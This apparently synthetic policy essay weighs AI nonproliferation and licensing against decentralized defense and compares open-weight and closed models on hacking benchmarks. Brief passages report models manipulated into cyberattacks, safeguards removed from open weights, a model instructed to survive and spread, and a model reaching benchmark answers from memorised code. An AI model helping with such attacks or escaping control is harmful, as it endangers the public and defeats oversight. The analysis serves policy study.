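# Is Central Control of Dangerous AI Feasible? Nonproliferation and Licensing as the Baseline for Judging Decentralized Defense

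## What nonproliferation and licensing are, and the claim that they cannot work

AI nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, is the effort to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to people who do not yet have them. Such capabilities include guiding a novice through making a pathogen, or finding and exploiting flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Licensing is narrower. It is a legal rule that nobody may train, release, export or use a model without an authority's prior permission. The two overlap, since a licence is one way to prevent spread. Together they make up central control, which restricts access to a capability at its source.

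A government can apply controls at the source to the chips used to train an AI model, the file that training produces, or the service that sells access to the model. The file contains the model's weights, which are numbers that a developer produces by running a training program on specialised chips. The computing power of those chips is called "compute". Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it, which makes the model "closed". Others publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight", and anyone can then download, run and modify it.

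Decentralized defense, or hardening, makes many separate targets harder to harm, whoever holds the capability, and does not restrict the capability at its source. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and then a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails, breaks into an arms manufacturer's files and sells the designs to a foreign state. Central control acts on the first two steps and hardening on the last three. To harden itself, the manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, train them to spot such emails, and plant false documents on its servers.

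### Nonproliferation as its advocates propose it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a full case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want to keep weaponizable AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do not expect to keep it from great powers, and propose separately that these states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. The common objection that China will develop such AI anyway therefore mostly does not apply to their proposal, unless China then publishes what it has.

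Compute security is the first of their three pillars. Governments would treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for licences naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and firms with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale. Inspectors would check that the declared chips were still on site. New firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could let a chip estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut itself down in a country where it wasn't permitted.

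Information security, the second pillar, protects model weights and the research behind them from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and his co-authors want it to be strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders with an ideological motive. They call security against the most capable states implausible, partly because it would drive out the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They worry more about publication than espionage, since nobody can recall published weights, and they suggest an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

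The third pillar, which Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security and others call AI safeguards, covers models that the public can reach through a service. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are, so that a virologist can get access that an anonymous user cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues want mandatory government tests of these safeguards, but not licensing. They argue that best practice changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly liable when someone uses its model to cause grave harm. One can therefore support nonproliferation and licences for chip sales while opposing licences for models.

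No part of this scheme has to be leak-proof. The three write that firmware controls should lower the expected number of working smuggled chips, and they compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so one can stop what another misses.

### Decentralized defense, and its best-known advocate

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, gave hardening a philosophy and a name, "d/acc". He introduced it in a late 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto of similar title. In a passage quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, the "d" could mean defensive, decentralized or differential. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a sequel written a year later, defined the term as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies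 that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that do not give more power to a central authority.

His examples include wastewater monitoring, filtered indoor air, open-source vaccines and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid had it struck in an earlier decade. Clean air, cheap virus tests and simple precautions followed by about 60% of people stop it within two months. The scenario illustrates the thousands of small defenses he has in mind, which nobody has to command, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

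Buterin objects to central control largely because those who hold it can themselves be the danger. He cites government-funded virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic (a disputed hypothesis) and the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the disease was airborne. Safety rules also tend to exempt the military, which he considers the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

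Buterin does not conclude that control is impossible, though, and proposes a hardware "soft pause" in case AI risk turns out to be high and time short. He would first try legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If stronger measures proved necessary, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. In the more advanced version, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted chip that let the hardware run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would serve every device, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising them all, or quietly exempt an army.

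By the definition above, this is a strong form of central control. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025) reports that Buterin repeated the idea that December, when he preferred such a "pause button" to Senator Sanders's moratorium on data centers. He calls it a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He still thinks the year or two would be very valuable to a society that used the time. His pause targets the most advanced systems of the day, which is a different task from keeping one fixed capability, such as help with a bioweapon, out of everyone's hands.

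### The argument from infeasibility

Others who favour hardening treat central control as a lost cause. In its general form the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Dangerous AI capability will spread to malicious actors whatever governments and companies do.
2. Central control is therefore wasted, or does harm.
3. So resources should go to hardening.

People who hold the first premise usually point to four ways AI capabilities escape control. Developers publish open weights, and a small team can then cheaply strip out the safeguards, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Training also gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company that claimed two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Rivals copy closed models by stealing the weights or by training their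 own model on the closed model's answers (distillation), and an essay on Lawfare, a national-security law site, describes AI knowledge as "leaky" for that reason. Buyers can also get around compute controls by obtaining chips under a valid licence in one country and shipping them to another.

The second premise does not follow from the first alone. Even if the spread is certain, its date may depend on policy, and a control that delays it by two years is a waste only if nobody does anything useful in that time. The argument also relies heavily on the word "whatever," even though developers decide whether to release models openly and governments decide how strictly to inspect.

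Another argument for the second premise is that control might do too much harm even if it worked and no weights ever leaked. Security Boulevard's *Trying to Control AI is Like Holding Sand* (2026) reports that a growing coalition of security professionals thinks limits on frontier models may weaken defenders more than attackers. Defenders must understand a vulnerability to fix it, and a model that cannot reason about attacks is little help in preventing them. A government could meet this objection by giving vetted defenders access, but vetting would not address the claim that attackers will get the model regardless. The two arguments need separate treatment, though writers on the subject often move from one to the other within a paragraph.

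### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to all three steps in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use nonproliferation to mean export controls on hardware and software, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open weights. They call it infeasible to enforce. They argue that the technical knowledge is already widespread and that states can easily afford the training, so controlling it would take unprecedented international coordination. Malicious actors can also ignore licensing rules, and enforcement would have to become more draconian as training gets cheaper.

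They also argue that controls would cause harm. Fewer developers would mean a more concentrated market and a software monoculture, in which one flaw exposes every application built on the same model, as happened with the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that safety work requires. These harms are in some tension with the claim that controls cannot work, since a control that stopped nobody would not concentrate the market. Both claims can hold only if the rules bind law-abiding firms and universities while attackers evade them. That is plausible, but it is a narrower claim than infeasibility and needs its own evidence about which attackers evade the rules.

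Their 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had defended such intervention, and emphasizes its burdens. Kapoor and Narayanan write that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and even so they took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They think AI has no such bottleneck, and that export controls on chips can delay public access to a capability by a few months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to decide which models anyone may release, and restrict open weights and even paid access to capable closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that tests before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But they object to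 making nonproliferation the main defense, because a single breakthrough in cheap training can defeat it, and they think it unwise to have built no other defenses by then.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, concedes even more in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a direct reply to Hendrycks and his co-authors. She accepts most of their reasoning: AI will probably make mass-casualty attacks easier, some groups will attempt them, and society is not ready. She rejects their conclusion that only a hardcore regime of denial can manage the risk, because the cost of matching any given level of AI performance keeps falling. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors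 would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become more invasive and less effective.

That is an argument against indefinite control. Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability, when defenders know what is coming and can prepare. She wants to lengthen it through better forecasting of what models will soon be able to do and through limited, targeted nonproliferation. She values the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She also reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want roughly this, a delay of a year or two. Their remaining disagreement with her is mostly about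 emphasis and how much surveillance a delay justifies.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* (2026) criticizes only one pillar, the denial of chips. The center, a policy research group, compares AI to malware rather than uranium. It warns against overrating chip denial and suspects that the policy protects incumbent firms. It would rather focus on the places where people reach deployed models, using cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. But a company that checks identities and cuts off suspicious users is restricting access at the source, which comes close to the third pillar of *Superintelligence Strategy*. By hardening, the center largely means protecting the AI service against misuse, which does nothing to protect a hospital from an attacker who has downloaded a model.

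Bernardi et al. make the mildest claim, that control at the source becomes "less feasible" as the number of developers grows. They cite a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had already been trained with more compute than GPT-3. They conclude that governments should not rely on such control alone, and they present adaptation as a complement to it. They add that controls on whichever systems are most advanced at the time may stay workable after controls on all systems above a fixed level of capability have failed.

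So few of the writers who have worked the case out in detail accept the unqualified first premise, that nothing anyone does will affect the spread. They object to control that is permanent, that has to stop every leak, or that takes money and attention away from hardening. Hardening has feasibility problems too, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. The US federal government is not known for doing these well, and they call its record on resilience so far underwhelming. Control will lose if one compares it as governments would really run it, leaks included, with hardening as a well-run country would do it. The reverse comparison would favor control just as unfairly. The claim that central control cannot work is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative to compare it with.

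## Deciding who is to be kept out, of what, and for how long

The claim that central control cannot work is also too vague to be true or false until someone says which actor the control should stop, which capability it should withhold, and for how long. Nobody can keep the Chinese government from ever building a model that finds software flaws. Keeping a teenager from getting expert help with smallpox for the next six months is much easier, and a government could do that even if it failed completely to restrain China.

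People on every side leave unstated who should be kept out, of what, and for how long. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit offensive cyber capability to benign actors. Dividing actors into benign and not benign puts a bored student in the same group as a foreign intelligence service. Officials can also draw the line badly. Also in June 2026, the White House put two models made by the AI company Anthropic, Fable and Mythos, under export controls that covered all foreign nationals, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. On its face, such a rule excludes a security engineer at a hospital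 in an allied country but not an American criminal.

Five steps fill the blanks.

1. Name the harm, and the level of AI help that would make it likely. An example is guidance good enough for someone without laboratory training to make a known virus.
2. List the actors who want to cause that harm and lack only that help. Leave out anyone who can already do it unaided.
3. For each remaining actor, find the routes to the help. It can train a model, steal one, download one, or rent one through a service.
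4. Estimate how long defenders need to make the harm much rarer or much milder.
5. Ask whether any control could close all of the actor's routes for that long.

Chip controls hinder training a dangerous model, information security hinders stealing one, limits on publishing weights hinder downloading one, and account checks and refusals hinder renting one. An actor needs only one of these routes, so a company that guards its weights perfectly does not stop a gang that can download an equally good model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, therefore sees no value in securing copies of a model whose weights are already public.

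### Five kinds of actor

The cost of training a model separates these actors far more sharply than the cost of using one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights of such a model can run it for an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words.

Without AI, a lone individual can run hacking tools that other people wrote and can do crude physical damage. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recorded in September 2025, Toner recalls hearing how easily someone could poison a town's water or build a bomb from goods on sale past airport security. She knew of nobody who had done either, though she was less sure about the water, and she thinks people overstate how inevitable severe misuse is. An individual with a few gaming chips can run a downloaded model but cannot train an advanced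 one. Most could not steal one unless they worked for the developer, though Hendrycks and colleagues do worry about employees who would release weights out of conviction. Account checks and limits on publication therefore constrain lone individuals, while chip controls do not.

Criminal groups have money, skill and an established business that predates AI. ShinyHunters, a hacking collective, steals companies' data and threatens to leak it unless they pay. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate that broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Account checks are weak against these criminals because they use other people's accounts. One attacker worked for about three weeks on a stolen access key. Anthropic picked these cases as the most notable it had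 found, so they are evidence of what such groups can do but little evidence of how often they do it.

Criminals and beginners also gain different things from AI. *Threat Models*, a chart by the AI security company Irregular, lists the ability to run a whole attack from end to end as the gain for a technical non-expert. For an expert group such as a crime organisation, it lists the ability to attack hardened targets and to produce tailored phishing messages in bulk. Criminals might also steal a model's weights. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and matches a level of security to each. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, explains that level one holds off amateurs, level three holds off crime syndicates or insiders, and level five is for a developer that a nation state has made a priority target.

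Terrorist organisations want mass casualties, and a few have come close without AI. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues say the cult had limited expertise and argue that a similar group with step-by-step AI guidance on pathogens could do far worse. Such a group can download or rent a model, and might steal one with an insider's help, but it could hardly train one. If lack of expertise is what holds such a group back, withholding model weights and making models refuse reliably matter more against it than against any other actor.

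Minor states are harder to place. Hendrycks and colleagues class pariah states with terrorists, but they also say that North Korea has taken billions through computer intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. A state like that has trained hackers who can try to steal model weights. It lacks a supply of advanced chips, so chip controls hinder it from training its own model but do much less to stop it from running someone else's.

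Major states can train their own models, steal other developers' models, or rent access to them. Toner thinks the United States is not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models, according to her interviewer Wiblin's summary. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated the company's coding tool into trying to break into about thirty targets. Better refusals would have inconvenienced that group, but China has engineers who can build a substitute. Chip controls are the only controls at the source that slow a major state much, and they cannot shut it out.

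AI is weakening some of these distinctions. Anthropic's investigators write that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that their cases include an exploit-writing operation run by Chinese undergraduates. Differences in skill are shrinking faster than differences in compute, and a student who rents a model capable of professional-level hacking still can't train one.

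### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The second blank, the capability, can be a moving level or a fixed one. A control has what Toner calls a "frontier target" if it aims at the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do. It has a "fixed-capability target" if it aims at one level of ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, even after the best models have moved well beyond it. The cost of building the most advanced model rises each year, while the cost of matching any level already reached falls. Help with bioweapons and with attacks on infrastructure is a fixed-capability target, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the task.

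Her thought experiment about the shrinking amount of uranium in a bomb concerns the fixed kind. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability first takes 100,000 chips, and a man has eight in his basement. He is short by a factor of 12,500, or between 13 and 14 halvings. At that pace, eight chips would be enough after about nine years, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time. Better chips and distillation would shorten the wait.

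But he doesn't have to train anything. If somebody publishes the weights of such a model after one year, he has the capability then, provided he can run it. In Toner's analogy, each would-be bomber refines his own uranium, whereas in AI one competent producer can supply everybody. That makes the capability spread faster, but it also means that for some years inspectors need to watch only the few organisations able to train such a model. The invasive regime she fears becomes necessary when training becomes cheap, so her argument is strongest against controls meant to last that long.

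The analogy is also loose because enriched uranium is the scarce, essential material in a bomb, while a model only gives advice. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs genetic material, equipment and some laboratory skill. Toner herself lists screening of DNA orders among the useful defenses, and screening still works once the advice is freely available.

Her distinction is clear in the case of chips. She calls export controls "useless" for preventing anyone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing how many players can build the clusters that train frontier models, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. She likewise doubts that location checks and shut-offs in a chip's firmware would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. She is right that export controls don't directly stop someone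 with a few chips in a basement, but they can delay that person indirectly. If the model they download came from a company in a country short of chips, the shortage that slowed the company also delayed the download. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that chip controls can cause a delay of a few months at most.

Some people reply that the frontier is what matters for misuse too, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with last year's. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases, and treats it as one way to use the time before a capability spreads. But somebody has to use the newer model to protect the defended system. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure leave software unpatched for years, sometimes because the system must never stop and sometimes because the firm that wrote the software no longer exists.

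Toner also limits her argument to people misusing AI, excluding AI systems that escape human control. Societies have a long record of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands but no experience with machines more capable than people, so she is much less hopeful that they could adapt to a loss of control. Someone who fears that outcome can therefore accept everything she says about terrorists and still want strict control of the largest training runs.

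However, the boundary is less clear than that. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a loss of control that starts when one person takes a capable model without safeguards and instructs it to survive and spread. An early attempt, "ChaosGPT", was ineffective. If a later model could do it, the danger would no longer be limited to the frontier, and that level of ability would get cheaper every year. Controls on the frontier would then delay the danger, as they do with misuse, but there is no long record of adapting to loss of control.

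### How a capability passes from a state to a basement

Publication links the problem of keeping AI from states to that of keeping it from non-state actors, though Hendrycks and colleagues mostly treat the two separately. If a state can't be kept from getting a capability, that state can publish it, or let its companies do so, and anyone with a modest computer then has it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear publication more than espionage partly because it gives the capability to terrorists, who are far more likely than governments to make bioweapons.

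Publishing a model also removes the provider's oversight of its use. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong, cheap model, Pan and Cheng (2025) wrote in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that when users run it on local hardware, no provider can detect misuse or enforce safeguards. So the objection that China will build dangerous AI anyway does not show that central control is infeasible unless China will also publish it. A government can insist on having a model without publishing it.

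Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened experts for an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by four participants from the two delegations. Kyle Chan writes that both countries have a national interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks on their infrastructure and public. He proposes common rules on what models may output, so that attackers cannot turn to the laxer country ("safety arbitrage"), and shared information about people caught trying. He also proposes a hotline in case an attacker makes a strike look as if it came from the other country.

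Zheng Lefeng agrees about this interest and says the two governments could negotiate over it because they would restrict third parties and leave each other's AI development alone. Zheng traces the success of nuclear nonproliferation to controls on materials, duties on every state to police its own territory, and a consensus that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Material controls transfer badly to AI, but duties and norms might transfer better. Pan and Cheng note that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges all states to pass and enforce laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors, and they want governments to affirm that it extends to AI.

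The other two essays are more cautious. Qi Haotian thinks cooperation is achievable in small steps but opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Michael O'Hanlon notes that computers and biological laboratories are harder to verify than arms because they lack a large, distinctive footprint. He doubts that joint measures will be enough unless the powers stop using the technology against one another.

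People who join such a dialogue probably believe in cooperation more than their governments do, and they cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* stresses that anyone can bypass the safeguards on published models, so Chan's rules on outputs also fail for those models. To keep a capability from terrorists, the two countries would have to agree on what their companies may publish, and Qi's objection is strongest against such an agreement.

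### Three capabilities, two kinds of actor, three durations

The table covers three capabilities: help with cyberattacks, help for a novice making a known pathogen, and frontier AI research, meaning AI systems that do much of the work of building better ones. Each time period starts when the first restricted model shows the capability. The entries are rough judgments, and "yes" means that governments and developers, if they tried, could keep most actors of that kind from having the capability.

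| Capability | Kept from | Six months | Two years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack help | Non-state actors | Partly: withheld weights stop most, but criminals steal accounts | Unlikely: someone publishes an equal | No |
| Cyberattack help | States | Minor states partly, major states no | No | No |
| Pathogen help for novices | Non-state actors | Yes, if every leading developer withholds weights and keeps safeguards | Only if American and Chinese developers both hold back | No, though DNA screening can outlast the control |
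| Pathogen help for novices | States | Little point: major states have their own virologists | Little point | No: treaties and deterrence have to do the work |
| Frontier AI research | Non-state actors | Yes: they lack the clusters | Probably, while training needs such clusters | Doubtful: today's level gets cheaper |
| Frontier AI research | States | Minor states yes, major states slowed | Minor states probably, major states slowed | No, unless states agree and can verify it |

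How much six months helps depends on how quickly the defender can patch. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, with control systems that go unpatched for years. Six months helps Chrome's users a great deal but a water plant hardly at all. In 2026, Anthropic used this kind of interval to give 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations access to Mythos, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Just Security, a national-security law site, reports that at least one group still got unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors.

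*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of such limits, asks whether restricting access to one provider's model controls the capability or only determines who can use it easily. The answer depends on who is being kept out. A lone individual mostly lacks an easy way to use the capability, so making it awkward to get may well be enough, but this will make no noticeable difference to a major state.

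The hardest disagreement in the pathogen rows is about how long the control must last. Toner separates novices making known pathogens from experts making new and worse ones, which usually involves specialised design software. In September 2025 she thought the world was clearly already in the adaptation buffer for novices. Her interviewer objected that adapting to the threat of new pandemics might prove too difficult, in which case nonproliferation would have been the only option. The control would then have to last indefinitely. Toner answered that she had rejected nonproliferation because she thinks the models will spread even if a lasting control is needed, not because it is unpleasant.

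Her answer is sound for the last column. It applies less to the two-year column, where extra months could be used to stockpile masks, speed up vaccine production and screen DNA orders. The number of extra months depends mainly on how soon after a restricted model appears someone publishes an equally capable one.

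## Measuring how far freely downloadable models trail the restricted ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, researchers test both kinds of model on the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model, and count the months between their releases. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) did this in *How far behind is open-source AI?* using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard general tests into one score. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

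GLM-5.2 was not nearly as good as the best closed model, though, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 at the time. When closed models improve quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker than the newest of them. Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have before attackers can download a model as good as today's best closed one, but not how much better closed models will be by then.

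Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a looser definition of matching. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. To judge significance, Epoch recalculated its index many times from resampled test scores and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

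Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public tests. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, and a model without enough public results gets no score. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by this measure the gap has widened slightly.

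### The lag in hacking ability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), is the fullest public study of the gap in hacking ability. AISI is a British government body that has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, at four levels of difficulty, from puzzles that a data analyst might solve to ones that call for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

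AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack through a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when Anthropic released it.

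From these results, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and because a stalled run may mean either that the model lacks a hacking skill or that it can't keep a long plan going. The short tasks also provide little evidence at the expert level, where the danger is greatest, because only 8 of the 70 are that hard. AISI warns that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

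The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks.

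The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and they call the results preliminary. They give no lag in months for this test, and estimating one would require an older closed model that scored about 32%.

Kimi K3 did much better in the simulated network. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that it completed the attack, "The Last Ones", in one attempt, while The Decoder reports that it got only halfway, which is probably its average. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5, released in April, had finished the same attack in two runs out of ten. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind GPT-5.5, judging only by whether a model can ever finish the attack. Its lag in building exploits was too large to estimate.

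The estimated lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro also depends on the test. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5 from August 2025. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was five months behind.

The evidence for biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. If that holds for help with pathogens, the ordinary lag is far shorter than the two years defenders might want, and developers would have to make up the difference by choosing not to publish their models.

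### Why the figures disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the length of the tasks. Open models look best on short, well-defined problems. In its own tests, described in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that GLM-5.2 did best on bounded technical tasks and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research against real software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. Irregular does not claim that the two models are equally capable.

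A test by the evaluation company Vals AI shows the same effect within a single comparison. In November 2026 Vals had several models break into two simulated corporate networks. Wired reported the results, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises them. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, available only to approved partners under a scheme called Daybreak, reached about 81% of its objectives, and an open DeepSeek model reached 73%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to get into one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21. If the averages weight both scenarios equally, DeepSeek must have been slightly ahead in the easier one, with about 78% against 75%.

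The gap between 73% and 81% is a difference in score on one day. Without an earlier closed model for comparison, it doesn't show how far behind the open model is in time, and eight points could be two months of progress or ten. The scores therefore don't support the headlines that described the open model as "nearly caught up".

The tools and budget that a tester gives a model also affect its results. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises research that grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. In that research, GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. GPT-5.3 Codex could do half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. When the researchers let it retry its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the figure rose to ten and a half hours. A small token budget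 can thus make a model look a generation older than it is. AISI checked for this by raising its own limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. However, AISI did not tune its setup to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security testing, got the result most favourable to open models. It built new web applications with 14 planted flaws in each and ran every model inside its own system of four cooperating agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The best of the five closed models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86% per run. With 14 flaws, the difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw.

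The applications were new, so no model could have memorised them, which strengthens the test. But A Security compared the open models with ordinary commercial ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not with the restricted models that defenders are relying on. The company also has a commercial interest in showing what its agents can do with a cheap model. Its test shows that open models are good enough to drive a well-built attack tool against small websites, but it gives little evidence of how far they trail the frontier.

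Memorisation could distort tests built on public code. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws testers had planted in open-source programs, code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation does not automatically favour open ones. It would favour them if their developers had trained harder on public benchmarks, as Epoch suspects.

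Other tests no longer clearly separate the models. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether a model can trigger memory bugs in open-source programs and then patch them. On 5 November the top model scored 80%, and the twentieth, GLM-5.3, scored 72%. Kimi K3, which trailed the leaders by 44 points on ExploitBench, was within about five points of the top model on CyberBench. A lag calculated from these scores would be close to zero.

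Vals also counts a refusal as a failure, which probably explains why OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 41%, below much weaker models. The score is somewhat realistic for an attacker who has to rent a closed model, since he would meet the same refusals. But it is useless for measuring how soon Astra's abilities will be downloadable, so AISI and CAISI were right to switch the safeguards off.

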